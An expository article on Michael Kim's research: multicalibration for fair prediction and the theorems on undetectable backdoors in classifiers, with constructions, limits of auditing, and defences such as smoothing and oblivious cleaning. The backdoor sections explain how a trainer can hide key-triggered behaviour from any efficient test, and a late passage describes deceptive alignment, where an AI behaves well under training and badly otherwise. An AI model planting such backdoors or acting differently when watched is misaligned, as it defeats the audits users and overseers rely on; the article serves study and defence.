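# Michael P. Kim on undetectable backdoors and multicalibration in machine learning

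## Michael P. Kim's career and the ideas his work rests on

Michael P. Kim is a theoretical computer scientist at Cornell University. He studies machine learning algorithms that make predictions about people, and what anyone can verify about such algorithms. He is known mainly for two bodies of work. The first is a theory of fair and trustworthy prediction centred on multicalibration, the condition that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies within many subgroups of a population at once. The second is a set of theorems about backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let the holder of a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. Kim and three co-authors proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

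### Career and stated aims

Kim's earliest listed papers, from 2015 and 2016, are about who can win a single-elimination tournament and how to rig one. He took his doctorate at Stanford under Omer Reingold, with the dissertation *A complexity-theoretic perspective on fairness* (2020). He then went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a fellow of the Miller Institute for Basic Research in Science, and the backdoor theorems date from his time there. His host was Shafi Goldwasser, who helped lay the mathematical foundations of cryptography in the 1980s (Quanta Magazine, *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*). In 2023 Cornell's college of computing announced Kim as one of 11 new faculty members, due to arrive in a later semester (India Education Diary, *11 new faculty to join Cornell Ann S. Bowers College of CIS*). He was still publishing with Cornell support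 in December 2025, when the current version of *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, a learning theory paper by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), appeared.

Kim set out his aims in a talk he gave at several universities in March 2023. In the abstract that UChicago CS posted for *Foundations for Responsible Machine Learning* (2023), he describes his research as building a theory of "responsible" machine learning, in response to concern that prediction systems behave badly toward people from marginalized groups. Multicalibration and a later framework, outcome indistinguishability, are the constructive part of that theory. He turns last to undetectable backdoors, which he describes as "a serious challenge for building trust". The biography in Princeton University's notice of the same talk, *Foundations of Responsible Machine Learning* (2023), also mentions his more general interest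 in what the "computational lens", meaning algorithms and complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires), can show about social and scientific problems.

Three complexity theorists have in turn used multicalibration to sharpen a classic result about hard problems. Kim called this "kind of an ideal outcome" for a theorist in Quanta Magazine's article *The Question of What's Fair Illuminates the Question of What's Hard*. His public record is technical, and his remarks to journalists keep to the results and their implications.

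### Predictors and calibration

A predictor is a function $p$ that gives each individual $x$ a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that some outcome will occur. The individual may be a borrower who might repay, a patient who might survive five years, or a day on which it might rain. Let $y = 1$ if the outcome occurs and $y = 0$ if it does not. The obvious benchmark is the predictor $p^*$ that gives the true probabilities, $p^*(x) = \mathbf{E}[y \mid x]$.

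The data, however, contain only outcomes, not values of $p^*$, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. A borrower who repaid might have had a true probability of repaying of 0.95 or 0.3. If a predictor makes large errors, the outcomes may be truly random, or they may come from a deterministic process too complicated for the predictor to capture. We can't tell which from the size of the errors alone.

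It is unclear what a true probability for one person means. If a lender knows only an applicant's age and income brackets, thousands of people share each description, and $p^*$ is the fraction of them who repay. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that this reading fails with modern data, because a genome or a browsing history describes only one person, leaving no group to count. Every $p^*(x)$ may be 0 or 1, and observed outcomes cannot rule that out.

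Calibration is a weaker requirement that can be tested with data. A predictor is calibrated if, among the individuals who receive probability $v$, about a fraction $v$ have the outcome. In symbols, $\mathbf{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v$ for every value $v$ that the predictor uses. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give an example with two cities. For the same ten winter days, a forecaster predicts a 0.8 chance of rain each day in city A and a 0.2 chance each day in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two of the days in B, so both forecasts are calibrated.

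Calibration is useful to people who act on forecasts. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. If the probability of rain is $q$, the average loss is $0.1(1-q)$ with an umbrella and $0.9q$ without one, so carrying one minimizes the average loss whenever $q$ is at least 0.1. Gopalan and Hu note that someone who has only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold as someone who knows the true probabilities. If the forecast isn't calibrated, that threshold may be wrong, and the user would first have to work out how often it rains when the forecaster says 10%.

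Calibration is still a weak requirement. A forecaster who predicts the yearly average every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Using averages in this way can harm people when the predictions are about them. Suppose 100 loan applicants come from one neighbourhood, and 50 have a 0.9 chance of repaying while 50 have a 0.1 chance. A predictor that gives all of them 0.5 is calibrated on the neighbourhood, since about half will repay. If the bank lends only above 0.7, it turns down all 100, including the 50 who are likely to repay.

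### The argument of the dissertation

Kim's dissertation starts from this kind of failure. He argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness lie near one of two extremes. Group fairness compares averages over a few large groups, usually defined by attributes such as race or gender. It is easy to check but gives little protection, as the neighbourhood example shows. Individual fairness protects each person but is very hard to achieve.

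The difficulty shows up in the best-known definition of individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed: treat similar individuals similarly. It presupposes a metric $d$, a number for every pair of people that expresses how different they are for the task at hand. A classifier $f$ is fair if, for every pair,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le d(x, x') + \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a small allowance for error. Somebody has to supply $d$. A difference in credit scores looks like a natural choice for lending, but the scores may carry old discrimination with them, and then experts have to judge similarity case by case. A population of one million contains about 500 billion pairs. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, observe that experts could realistically score only a small sample of pairs, and that no method can guarantee the condition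 for every pair from a sample.

Kim's solution is to require fairness for every subgroup in a rich collection, the class $\mathcal{C}$. The class contains the subgroups that some simple computation can pick out, such as a rule that combines four attributes or a small decision tree. The subgroups may overlap and need not be defined by race or gender. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every subgroup in $\mathcal{C}$ simultaneously. If some rule in the class separates the 50 good borrowers from the rest of their neighbourhood, a multicalibrated predictor can no longer give everyone there a score of 0.5.

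Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protect only subgroups that simple computations can identify, because protecting every conceivable subgroup would amount to perfect prediction, which no learner can achieve from a modest sample. They also consider when an auditor could fairly fault a predictor. If the auditor finds, after the fact, a set of people who did better than predicted, the learner may not have searched hard enough, or those people may have been lucky. The auditor's complaint is fair if an efficient rule could have found the set beforehand, but not if no such rule exists, since nobody could then have been expected to foresee the error.

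Kim, Reingold and Rothblum apply the same compromise to the similarity metric. They bound the average difference in treatment over each set of pairs of people in a class $\mathcal{C}$, rather than the difference for each pair. The bound is the average distance over that set plus a small allowance $\tau$. The number of expert judgments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of sets, provided no set is too small. The averaged bound still gives individuals some protection. If the experts' distances over one set average 0.01 and the allowance is also 0.01, at least 90 percent of the pairs in that set must receive scores within 0.2 of each other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

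The argument is persuasive about what a learner can achieve but less conclusive about what people are owed. A class of simple rules doesn't help someone whose merits only a complicated rule could detect, and whoever builds or regulates the system chooses the class. Kim treats that choice as an adjustable trade-off, in which a more powerful class protects more people but requires more data and computation.

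### Distinguishers and computational indistinguishability

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine the mayor of city A complaining about the forecast. Her city's two sunny days were just as sunny as those in city B, she says, so why did the forecaster give them a much lower chance of sun? The researchers reply that, a year ahead, nothing distinguished the days that would be sunny from those that would be wet. This reply depends on what an observer can tell apart, which cryptographers have long been able to define exactly.

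An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size $n$ of its input. For $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, too many for any computer to run. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives an object from one of two sources and outputs 1 or 0 to guess which source it came from. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on objects from each source. If the sources are a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, a distinguisher that sees a single toss and outputs 1 on heads has an advantage of 0.1.

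Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use the standard definition. Two families of sources, $P_n$ and $Q_n$, are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher $A$, which may toss coins of its own, satisfies

$$\left|\Pr_{Z \sim P_n}[A(Z) = 1] - \Pr_{Z \sim Q_n}[A(Z) = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The right-hand side stands for a negligible quantity, one that eventually falls below one over every polynomial in $n$.

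Two sources can meet this definition and still be very different. For example, a program that stretches a random 100-bit seed into a 200-bit string can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and would almost never mistake a truly random string for the program's output. But if the program is a good pseudorandom generator, an efficient observer can hardly do better than guessing at telling the two apart.

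Calibration can be described in the same way. One list pairs each forecast with the real outcome, and a second replaces each outcome with a coin toss weighted by the forecast. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs in the two lists have the same distribution. It is approximately calibrated when no distinguisher in a chosen family can tell the lists apart much better than chance. Outcome indistinguishability, which Kim developed with Dwork and others, extends the idea to distinguishers that are also given each individual's identity.

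### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers use reductions to prove that no efficient algorithm, including any not yet invented, can tell two things apart. For a backdoor, the proof shows how to turn any efficient algorithm that detects it into an efficient algorithm for a problem that researchers believe to be hard. The new algorithm encodes an instance of the hard problem as a model, runs the detector on it, and uses the detector's output to find the solution. If the hard problem has no efficient solution, the detector cannot exist.

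The proofs therefore depend on the assumption that the underlying problem is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues base some of their results only on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. They base others on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to decide whether the shortest distance between two grid points is below a given length or longer than that by a sizeable factor. They assume that even quantum computers cannot efficiently solve at least one of two such lattice problems, and post-quantum cryptography relies on the same assumption. Nobody has proved it. "Undetectable" in Kim's theorems therefore means undetectable unless someone makes a major breakthrough in algorithms. The guarantee also describes only what happens as $n$ grows, so for a model of a particular size, someone still has to work out how much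 computing time an attack would take.

The backdoor construction for arbitrary models relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The scheme is secure if every efficient algorithm without the private key has at most a negligible probability of producing a new valid signature, even when given signatures on messages it selects.

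Reductions can also prove that a task is feasible. In his dissertation, Kim shows how to turn a learning algorithm for the class $\mathcal{C}$ into a procedure that produces a multicalibrated predictor, so multicalibration is feasible whenever learning $\mathcal{C}$ is.

### Judging by what a bounded observer can check

Throughout this work, Kim and his co-authors judge properties such as accuracy and fairness by what an observer with limited computing power can check. Dwork, Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which half the people are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient algorithm can tell the halves apart. A perfect predictor, which would output 0 or 1 for each person, exists in principle, but the best feasible predictor outputs 1/2 for everyone. Although it is off by 1/2 for every individual, no observer with limited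 computing power could refute it from the outcomes, so it is a good predictor by this standard.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues apply the same standard to a model with a hidden backdoor. No efficient test can distinguish it from a clean model, just as none can distinguish the constant prediction 1/2 from the truth. But while nobody with realistic computing power could have improved on the constant prediction, the person who planted the backdoor has a key that lets them use it.

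## Undetectable backdoors and the limits of auditing a model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues open with the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier, which approves or rejects loans based on each customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the model on past applications that it had kept back and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company has built in a backdoor. It sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The paper asks whether any test could have warned the bank.

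### Defining an undetectable backdoor

The definitions start from an honest training procedure, $\mathsf{Train}$, which takes labelled data and returns a classifier $h$ that outputs −1 or 1. A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. $\mathsf{Backdoor}$ takes the same data and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. $\mathsf{Activate}$ takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns an input $x'$ with

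$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ caps the size of the change. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to $\mathsf{Train}$ if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that $\mathsf{Backdoor}$ returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that $\mathsf{Train}$ returns. It follows that the backdoored model must be as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise measuring its accuracy would expose it. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

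Black-box undetectability applies to detectors that can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box undetectability also applies to detectors that can read the complete model, including its weights. Both terms describe the access of the person checking the model, not the attacker's access.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing inputs altered with its key gives an attacker who lacks the key at most a negligibly better chance of producing a new altered input. The attacker has the model and may ask the key holder to alter as many inputs as she likes. The definition compares her with an attacker who has seen no altered inputs, because she might find some adversarial examples without help. Most classifiers already have these, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them.

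### The two theorems

One theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, and on all other inputs the model behaves exactly like the original. If a detector could tell the two models apart by querying them, at least one of its queries would have to contain a valid signature. Anyone could then forge signatures by running the detector and reading its queries, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme. The backdoor is also non-replicable because a secure scheme resists forgery even by someone who has seen many signatures.

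The proof shows slightly more than the definition requires. Even someone who has the full description of the backdoored model cannot efficiently find an input on which its output differs from the original model's.

The other theorem gives white-box undetectability, but for a particular kind of network. Random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, produces classifiers with one hidden layer:

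$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and the shifts $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then leaves them fixed. Only the output weights $w_i$ are learned from data. If the lattice assumption described earlier holds, this method has a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, even with every weight in view. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. (The proof also assumes that the trained classifier leaves no input extremely close to its decision boundary.)

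The honest and dishonest procedures differ only in where the $g_i$ come from, so any method that could tell the networks apart could also tell the random vectors apart. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had already shown that an efficient method for distinguishing vectors of this kind would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. That result assumes that the planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph, is computationally hard.

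### Why more testing doesn't help

If a random query triggers the backdoor with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, then a trillion random queries have about a $3 \times 10^{-27}$ chance of triggering it at least once. A tester who had made a trillion random queries every second since the Big Bang would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of having triggered it.

Even a perfect test record would prove little about whether the model has a backdoor. If $N$ random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95 percent confidence. For a trillion tests, that bound is three in a trillion, about $10^{27}$ times the rate in this example. The failure rate on random inputs is also the wrong thing to measure, because a customer who has paid for the company's help triggers the backdoor every time. Choosing queries cleverly wouldn't help the bank either, since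 the reduction to forgery covers every efficient way of choosing them.

### How far "impossible" reaches

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". They prove this for a bank that can only query the model, but their conclusion is broader than their theorems for a bank that has the weights.

The signature backdoor may be visible to anyone who reads the model, because the model has to contain a procedure for checking signatures. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes of a lecture by Kim's co-author Vinod Vaikuntanathan, say that someone with the weights could inspect this procedure directly. If the bank found it, the bank would know that the model was backdoored but could not activate the backdoor. The 2022 paper does not try to hide the procedure, though it suggests that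 a version built from lattice-based signatures might look more like an ordinary network.

The random-features backdoor is hidden from anyone who inspects the weights, but it has other weaknesses. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, far fewer than modern networks have. Anyone who sees a single input before and after alteration can work out the key and use it on any other input. The paper also did not show that the backdoor survives further training, and practitioners usually go on to train the layers that this method leaves random.

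Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also object that the 2022 paper never compares what the key holder can do with what everyone else can do. They point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor would still be undetectable, but it would give its owner no special power. Their theorem extends white-box undetectability to a large class of deep networks, for backdoors that make very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

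The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor for a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. So none of the backdoors it describes has every property an attacker would want.

The theorems also show that a trainer could plant a backdoor, but they don't estimate how many trainers have done so. Kim told IEEE Spectrum, in an article that BINUS University reposted as *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, that the results do not mean all machine-learning algorithms "out there have backdoors, but they could." He also said that the backdoors would escape detection strategies that nobody has developed yet. That is true of efficient strategies with the kind of access each theorem allows, provided the cryptographic assumptions hold.

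### Certificates of robustness

The theorems also bear on a more common safety check, the robustness certificate, which guarantees that no small change to an input will flip a model's output. Geometry puts some limits on such guarantees. Choi and Wu consider a classifier that errs on 1 percent of all strings of $n$ bits. Almost every string then lies within a distance of order $\sqrt n$ flips from an error, or roughly a thousand flips for a million bits. Certificates therefore have to be limited to smaller changes. Backdoors can work at that scale too, with changes of size $n^{\varepsilon}$ for an $\varepsilon$ as close to zero as the attacker likes.

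Suppose a training algorithm always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples within the certified range. By the signature theorem, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that no efficient algorithm could distinguish from these by querying it, even though every input to it has an adversarial example. An efficient certifier that relies on queries must therefore approve robust and backdoored classifiers almost equally often, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. This means that a certifier that never approves a backdoored model will almost never approve a robust one.

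A backdoored model would pass an audit in which hired experts attack it. Because the backdoor is non-replicable, experts without the key could not find the adversarial examples it creates.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say that this argument applies to any robust learning algorithm anyone might ever develop. This is true for certifiers that only query the model. For certifiers that read its weights, it is true only if the training algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor, which the paper proves for its two methods of training networks with one hidden layer. Still, the random-features proof allows any method of learning the output weights, including methods designed to produce certifiably robust linear models, so knowing that the company had used one would not help the bank.

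### Defences that skip detection

If the bank can't find a backdoor, it may still be able to prevent one or disable it. Cryptographic protocols let a provider prove that it ran a specified program on specified data. Such a proof would not by itself expose the random-features backdoor, because that trainer does run the right program, so the bank also has to make sure that the random numbers are genuine. It can supply them itself, demand a proof that the company sampled them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Producing these proofs takes the company considerably more work than training alone. A more serious limit is that the bank must specify the exact training algorithm. If it is paying for expertise as well as computing power, there is no agreed program to check.

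The bank could also train the delivered model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that any neural network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function but is unchanged by gradient descent, the standard training method. However, a bank that tried to train such a network and saw that none of its weights changed would have good reason to be suspicious.

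The paper's own defence is to smooth the model. Instead of using the output at $x$, the bank averages the outputs at random points around $x$, drawn from a normal distribution of width $\sigma$. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the averaged model $\bar h$ satisfies

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt 2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|,$$

whatever the attacker did to the original. Nearby applications must then get similar scores, so the profile-cleaning service stops working for small enough changes. The cost is accuracy. If the inputs are spread uniformly over some region and the true function changes at a rate of at most $L$, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. The bank can check the loss of accuracy on its own data.

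Under the theorem, evaluation takes a constant number of queries. By the paper's formula, that is about 1,060 queries per prediction to get within 0.1 of the average with 99 percent confidence. The robustness guarantee can also be weak at realistic sizes. In the paper's worked example, $L$ is at most $d^{-3/4}$ and the width is $d^{1/4}$ times the model's error. With an error of 0.1, the guarantee limits the effect of one flipped bit to 1/4 only when the input has more than 500 million bits. This is a worst-case bound, and experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter suggest that smoothed networks often remain accurate in practice.

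The bank must also know roughly how large the attacker's changes will be. A company that knows $\sigma$ can plan for larger changes, and the bank can respond only by averaging more widely, which eventually makes the model useless for honest applicants. Choi and Wu describe a simpler defence against the signature backdoor, in which the bank overwrites the part of the input that would hold the signature, but this works only if the bank knows which part that is.

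### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), Or Zamir, another of Kim's co-authors, compared this kind of defence to hand gel, which removes germs without anyone needing to know whether there were any. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues formalised the idea as theorems in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024).

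They first explain why smoothing is not enough. Suppose a tax authority buys a model to flag fraudulent returns, and the seller has secretly blacklisted certain people. The seller can corrupt the model's output at every point near a blacklisted person's return. Smoothing averages the output over that neighbourhood, so the answer is stable but still wrong. The neighbourhood is too small to affect the model's overall accuracy.

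Their alternative is to query the model on random inputs that look like ordinary data and reconstruct the answer from its outputs. The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10 but errs on 15 percent of inputs, chosen at random. To compute 3 + 4, one picks a random number, say 8, and uses the program to compute 3 + 8, which is 1, and 4 − 8, which is 6. A third query, 1 + 6, gives 7. Each query fails with probability about 15 percent, so the result is wrong at most about 45 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority result makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out where the program errs.

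The same approach works for a model if the true labels are structured enough that the answer at one input is related to the answers at others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it can clean individual predictions when the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. It can clean a whole model when the labels are close to a function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender needs only query access to the model and makes no uncheckable assumptions about it. The cleaned predictions or model are essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

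The defence requires strong assumptions about the labels, and the paper proves that no such defence can work for all data distributions. Outsourcing also makes least sense when these assumptions hold, since a bank whose loan outcomes followed a nearly linear rule could probably learn the rule itself. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

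### Checking inputs as they arrive

A bank could also leave the model alone and examine each application for signs of a trigger. This differs from the problem in Kim's theorems, where the detector must judge a model without seeing a suspicious input, but it may still be hard. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) cites a 2022 result by Tramèr that detecting small adversarial changes is as hard as classifying the changed inputs correctly, if computing time is ignored.

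In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a data distribution and a function $f$ from some class. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class that disagrees with $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily.

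With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails about one time in a thousand, up to a constant. If it affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do little better than guess. The winning strategy is to learn new functions from small samples of the suspect model's behaviour, let them vote on the given input and raise an alarm if they disagree with the model. Small samples will probably miss the corrupted inputs.

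Christiano and colleagues show that when computing time is limited, any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Decision trees can be defended faster than they can be learned, at least when inputs are uniformly random bits. A backdoor that affects few inputs must involve a leaf at the end of a long path. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, an ordinary input reaches a depth of 40 or more with probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-40}$, about one in a billion, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever an input goes that deep.

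If one-way functions exist and programs can be efficiently obfuscated, then no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size, even when the defender is shown the trigger. Obfuscating programs means scrambling them so that nobody can tell apart two programs with the same behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. They doubt that defences based on relearning would work against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the decision-tree check does. Unlike the bank, a developer would also have a complete record of how the model was trained, which may be enough to find the trigger even in an obfuscated model.

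## Multicalibration and fairness to groups that can be identified

A planted backdoor affects inputs so rare that an efficient test won't find them. Ordinary prediction errors often affect whole groups of people that a simple rule can identify, and a learner can find and correct those errors.

Suppose 200 people apply for loans. The 100 people in group A each have an 80 percent chance of repaying, and the 100 in group B each have a 20 percent chance. A lender gives all 200 a score of 0.5. As in the neighbourhood example, the scores are calibrated, but they are 0.3 too low for everyone in A and 0.3 too high for everyone in B.

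### Correcting one group at a time

Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average over every group $S$ in the chosen class $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\left|\mathbf{E}_{x \sim S}\left[p(x) - p^*(x)\right]\right| \le \alpha,$$

where $x \sim S$ means a random member of $S$ and $\alpha$ is a small allowance for error. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains group A, the lender's scores fail. The correction step that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use compares the total the scores predict with an estimate from observed outcomes, and spreads the difference evenly over the group. The scores predict 50 repayments in A and the data show about 80, so each member gains 30/100, or 0.3. Each member of B loses 0.3. The scores are now 0.8 and 0.2, which are correct.

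Averages can still hide unfair treatment. Suppose the lender gives half of group A a score of 1 and the other half 0.6, although everyone in the group has the same 0.8 chance. The average is right, but a bank that lends only above 0.7 turns down 50 people who are as likely to repay as the 50 it accepts. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring, for every $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every score $v$,

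$$\left|\mathbf{E}_{x \sim S}\left[p^*(x) \mid p(x) = v\right] - v\right| \le \alpha.$$

The condition may fail on up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, because some scores go to too few people to check. The correction step now works on members of a group who share a score. In group A, it raises scores of 0.6 by 0.2 and lowers scores of 1 by 0.2.

How much multicalibration protects people depends on which groups the class $\mathcal{C}$ contains. Suppose group A consists of renters with long job histories and homeowners with short ones, group B consists of everyone else, and all four combinations are equally common. Then A contains half of all renters, half of all homeowners, half of the people with long job histories and half of those with short ones. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only groups defined by a single attribute, a score of 0.5 for everyone passes every test. If it also contains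 groups defined by two attributes, the same scores fail. The number of groups grows quickly as more attributes are combined. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by a combination of four.

### What the 2018 theorems establish

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts by giving everyone a score of 1/2. It then looks for a group whose members with a given score have an average outcome clearly different from that score, corrects those scores, and repeats until it finds no such group. Correcting one group can upset another that overlaps it, but the process still ends because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities overall. In the loan example, the sum of squared errors starts at $200 \times 0.3^2 = 18$, falls to 9 after the correction to A and reaches 0 after the correction to B. If every group contains at least a fraction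 $\gamma$ of the population, the algorithm needs at most on the order of $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ corrections.

Learning from a limited sample is harder, because the algorithm chooses each test in light of earlier results and may end up fitting accidents in the data. The solution borrows from differential privacy, a method for answering questions about a dataset while revealing little about any one record. The algorithm submits its current guess for a group and learns the group's average only if the guess is clearly wrong. With this safeguard, it needs

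$$O\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}\right)$$

labelled examples. The logarithm makes rich classes affordable, since for 63 million groups it is only about 18. The other terms are expensive. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.1, the formula gives about 180 million examples, before any constant factor.

Later work has greatly reduced the number of examples needed. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, adds up each group's errors over all the scores and calls the worst group's total $\varepsilon$. By that measure, the 2018 algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ examples, while Collina and colleagues have shown that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ are necessary and sufficient for finite classes. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these come to ten million and one thousand examples, again before other factors. Okoroafor's algorithm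 achieves the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ dependence without listing every group.

Running time is a separate problem, because the basic 2018 algorithm may have to check every group in the class each time round. A weak agnostic learner, which finds a rule correlated with a set of labels whenever some rule in the class is correlated with them, could speed up the search. If the labels encode the predictor's current errors, any rule the learner finds can be used to improve the predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any efficient multicalibration algorithm for a class can be used to build a weak agnostic learner for it. Such learning is believed to be hard in general. Under cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any method that works for every class must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

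Multicalibration requires little loss of accuracy. For any collection of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within $6\alpha$ of the best in the collection. This bound is loose, since at $\alpha = 0.01$ it allows an extra error of 0.06, and scoring everyone 0.5 in the loan example gives an error of only 0.09. More strongly, if multicalibrating a predictor changes its scores substantially, the new scores are more accurate.

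### Rankings

Universities and disaster-relief teams often need a ranking rather than probabilities. In *Learning from Outcomes*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2019) ask when outcome data justify a ranking. The first condition they consider, that the ranking come from scores that are right on average for every group in $\mathcal{C}$, is too weak. Suppose everyone in group $S$ has a 0.8 chance of graduating and everyone else has a 0.5 chance. Someone could score $S$ correctly and give each applicant outside $S$ a 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. The averages would almost certainly be right for every large group fixed in advance, but about half of the applicants outside $S$ would rank above everyone in $S$.

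To close this gap, Dwork and colleagues also apply the condition to the groups that the ranking creates, such as the members of $S$ who share a rank. Any multicalibrated predictor produces a ranking that meets this stronger condition. Conversely, if a ranking meets it, the scores that justify the ranking are close to multicalibrated.

### Error rates, poor data and past injustice

After the correction, a bank that lends above 0.7 accepts everyone in group A, including about 20 people who will default. It rejects everyone in group B, including about 20 who would have repaid. Many people would call this unfair because every good borrower in A gets a loan and no good borrower in B does. A fairness condition called balance formalizes this complaint by requiring people with the same outcome to have the same average score in every group. Except in degenerate cases, no predictor can be both balanced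 and calibrated.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that the true probabilities usually violate balance too. The rain forecasts for the two cities violated it because nobody could have identified the dry days a year ahead. The reply is convincing for weather, but a lender could often learn more about group B by collecting better records, and multicalibration doesn't require the lender to do so.

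The guarantee also means little when data are scarce, because no algorithm can extract information that the data do not contain. If few members of a group have ever received loans, there may be too few examples to tell its good borrowers from the rest. Dwork and colleagues describe a poor school that offers no advanced classes, so its best students cannot show that they would do well in them.

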